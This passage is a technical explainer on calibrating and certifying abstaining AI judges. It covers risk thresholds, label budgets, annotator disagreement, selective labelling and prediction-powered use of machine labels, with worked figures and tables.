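| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.1% | 61.8% | 93.3% |

Thresholds set with labels from RewardBench, the easiest of the three benchmarks, were too loose for Chatbot Arena, where risk reached about twice the target. Thresholds set with labels from the harder MT-Bench kept risk on RewardBench between 3.5% and 5.3% but reduced coverage by 24 to 32 points. Thresholds mostly transfer between benchmarks of similar difficulty, as Badshah and colleagues say, but Qwen2.5-7B had a risk of 12.2% on MT-Bench with labels from Chatbot Arena.

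A developer who has 1,000 old labels from different material may therefore be better off with 200 new ones, because more old labels would only estimate the wrong threshold more precisely.

### Items on which people disagree

Some escalations reflect real disagreement among people. In the comparison by Jung and colleagues mentioned in the first section, each item had three to five labels. On average, 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority on items the judge answered, compared with 81.5% on items it declined. The two groups of items didn't differ significantly in the relative length of the answers or in how much their wording overlapped.

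A share of 0.815 is lower than it sounds, because even if annotators tossed coins, the majority side would contain 75% of them on average with three annotators and 69% with five. People evidently found many of the declined items hard to decide.

One person can label such an item, but another might well have chosen the other answer. A reliable label requires several people per item, which makes escalation more expensive, so it sometimes makes more sense to record a tie.

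Discarding the declined items can also bias comparisons between models if abstention is related to how well a model performs, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) warn in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. For instance, if a judge tends to decline the pairs that a new chatbot narrowly wins, the remaining pairs will understate its win rate, even if the judge's verdicts meet the agreement target.

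### When extra labels pay for themselves

For the judge with R(c) = 0.2c, going from 500 to 1,000 labels raises typical certified coverage from 35.6% to 40.4%, which saves 4.8 escalations per 100 items. If a calibration label costs as much as an escalation, the extra 500 labels recover their cost after about 10,400 items. The next 1,000 labels save only 3.1 escalations per 100 items and recover their cost after about 32,000 items.

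These figures assume that the calibration items are separate from the items the developer needs to evaluate. Often they come from the same pool, so the developer needs no further verdict on the labelled items, many of which the judge would have escalated anyway. In that case, the first break-even point falls to about 4,700 items. The table shows the total number of human labels needed for calibration and escalations in pools of different sizes.

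| Calibration labels | Pool of 2,000 items | Pool of 10,000 items | Pool of 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,683 | 8,275 | 82,435 |
| 500 | 1,466 | 6,618 | 64,578 |
| 1,000 | 1,596 | 6,364 | 60,004 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,520 | 57,370 |
| 5,000 | – | 7,700 | 56,300 |

The developer in the first section has 100,000 pairs and would benefit from labeling several thousand of them for calibration. With 10,000 pairs, 1,000 labels is about right, but the choice between 500 and 2,000 makes little difference. The better score, with R(c) = 0.2c², would need only about 37,800 human labels for the pool of 100,000, including 500 for calibration.

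The break-even points depend on the prices of escalations and calibration labels. If escalations go to a stronger AI judge that costs a tenth as much as a person, the break-even points are ten times higher when the calibration items are separate. If each escalation needs three people and each calibration item needs only one, the break-even points are a third as high.

### Relaxing δ or α

A developer can also accept a weaker guarantee. Raising δ from 0.10 to 0.20 narrows the margin as much as having 2.3 times as many labels. For the judge with R(c) = 0.2c and 500 labels, this raises coverage from 36% to 41%, as noted earlier. It doesn't change the coverage the judge could reach with unlimited labels.

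Raising α does change that. At a 12% target, the same judge can attain 60% coverage, and 500 labels are typically enough to certify 46%. The true risk at the certified threshold is typically about 9%, still below the original 10% target, but roughly a third of calibration sets would now produce a threshold with a true risk above 10%.

With a weak judge, raising α by a few percentage points can increase coverage more than adding any number of labels. Under SCOPE, Qwen2.5-7B covered 1.8% of MT-Bench at α = 5%, 24.6% at 10% and 55.6% at 15%. Like δ, α should be chosen before calibration.

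### Labelling only the items that matter

Changing the testing procedure can restore some coverage without more labels. *Certified by Abstention* replaced a Bonferroni correction with fixed-sequence testing that started near the smallest group of items that could pass. This raised average coverage from 5% to 16% when the target error rate was three quarters of the overall error rate.

A developer can also avoid labelling items that the judge will certainly decline. In a random calibration set for the judge with R(c) = 0.2c, half the labels go to the less confident half of the items, where no threshold could meet the target, so those labels contribute nothing to the test. The developer could instead run the judge on unlabelled pairs, find the median confidence, and draw all 500 labels at random from the pairs at or above it. The exact test remains valid for every threshold at or above that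 cut-off, and typical certified coverage rises from 36% to about 40%, the same as with 1,000 ordinary labels. The developer has to choose the cut-off beforehand, perhaps from a pilot, and can't certify any threshold below it.

Reusing labels from escalated items adds no labeling cost, but those labels all come from items the judge declined. They can show that items just below the threshold have, say, a 17% disagreement rate, but they don't measure the rate above it.

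This matters more than it might seem. Suppose the judge with R(c) = 0.2c has certified 35.6% coverage with 500 labels, so the upper bound on its risk there is about 10%. The developer would like to loosen the threshold to 50% coverage. Thousands of escalations show that the extra items have a disagreement rate of 17.1%. The combined upper bound is then

(35.6 × 10% + 14.4 × 17.1%)/50 ≈ 12%

and the looser threshold fails, even though its true risk is exactly 10%. Any loosening fails in the same way, because it adds items with more than 10% disagreement to a group whose bound is already at the limit.

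The developer lacks information about accepted items, so people should check some of those too. In a pool of 10,000, checking a random 5% of accepted items takes 178 labels and doubles the evidence above the threshold. Combined with the labels people already provide for items below the threshold, this could raise certified coverage to about 41%, before any correction for testing a second time.

*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* offers a more general method. Each arriving item has a probability q of being labelled, which can depend on the item but must be above zero. Each labelled error counts 1/q times, so an error on an item with a 5% chance of being labelled counts as 20 errors. This weighting keeps the estimated risk correct on average, even though people label some kinds of item more often than others. The method feeds the weighted results into a betting test like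 the one described earlier.

Ideally, q is proportional to the standard deviation of the outcome. An item with a 20% chance of disagreement should get a label nearly three times as often as one with a 2% chance. But q should not be very small, because a single error could then count so heavily that the test's bets would have to be tiny.

In simulations and on ImageNet, with a budget of labels for 30% of the items, this method got closer to the best safe threshold than labelling everything or choosing items at random did with the same number of labels. Applying it to an abstaining judge would take some adaptation, because it assumes that risk falls steadily as the threshold tightens and it limits the average loss over all items, not over accepted verdicts. The developer could score each accepted item as its error minus α, as SCOPE does, and test thresholds in a fixed order, though the paper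 doesn't test this.

### Adding machine labels

A stronger model could supply thousands of extra labels at little cost. Using them as if they were human labels would break the guarantee, since the model makes mistakes too. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the human labels to correct for those mistakes:

estimated risk = (judge's disagreement with the model on unlabelled items) + (judge's disagreement with people − its disagreement with the model, on human-labelled items)

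The first term is very precise because there are many unlabelled items. The second corrects the first term's bias and varies little if the model usually agrees with people. The estimate is correct on average however bad the model is, but a bad model makes it noisier.

To reduce the noise in the estimate, the model has to be clearly better than the judge on the items where the judge is confident. In a pairwise comparison, the correction is nonzero exactly when the model and the human label differ. If the judge and the model each disagree with people on 10% of accepted items, the corrected estimate is about as noisy as one based on the human labels alone.

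Einbinder and colleagues also have a version for yes-or-no outcomes that uses the exact binomial bound. It did best with small samples in their ImageNet experiment, where the model's labels could never make the error rate look too high. When the model is labeling a judge's verdicts, its labels can do so, and the bound has to allow for those false alarms. In the example with 15 disagreements in 250 accepted items, the exact bound is 8.4%. Suppose the model catches 12 of the 15 and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of items, and the developer has 50,000 accepted items without human labels. The new bound is about 8.3%, barely lower, even though the model agrees with people more than 98% of the time.

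The other version handles false alarms better but is conservative when there are few labels. A variant based on a normal approximation is less conservative, but its guarantee doesn't always hold. In the ImageNet experiment with 130 labels, this variant missed its target in 18% of runs, more than the 10% allowed by δ = 0.10.

There is also a theoretical limit on what machine labels can save. Dorner and colleagues consider a developer who wants to estimate a model's average score from a few human labels and any number of verdicts from an AI judge. They prove that no unbiased method can do better than multiplying the number of human labels by

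1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human scores and the judge's. If the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model gets its task right, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor at most 2. In their experiments on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, it exceeded 2 only when strong models judged much weaker ones.

The result partly carries over to certifying thresholds. Here the "evaluated model" is the abstaining judge, its task is to match the human label on accepted items, and the stronger model checks its verdicts. Estimating the risk at one fixed threshold is the same problem, so the limit applies to the precision of an unbiased estimate. It doesn't strictly apply to a certificate, which needs an upper bound on the risk that holds with a few hundred labels. With large samples, the margin between the estimate and the bound is proportional to the standard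 error, so a factor of 2 is a sensible ceiling on the reduction in labels. The reduction can easily be smaller with a small-sample bound, as the example above shows. The limit assumes random sampling, so choosing which items to label could still reduce the number needed further.

Suppose the judge and the stronger model each agree with people on 90% of accepted items. If the stronger model is equally reliable whether the judge is right or wrong, the factor is 1.64. Typical certified coverage for the judge with R(c) = 0.2c would rise from 36% to at most about 39%. If the stronger model is wrong on half of the items the judge gets wrong, the factor is only 1.25. Shared errors may be common. In Dooskin's tests, AI judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other far more than any of them agreed with the real outcomes.

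A model that agreed with people on 97% of accepted items could help as much as having up to 3.7 times as many labels. But a developer who had such a model would probably gain more by sending it the escalated items.
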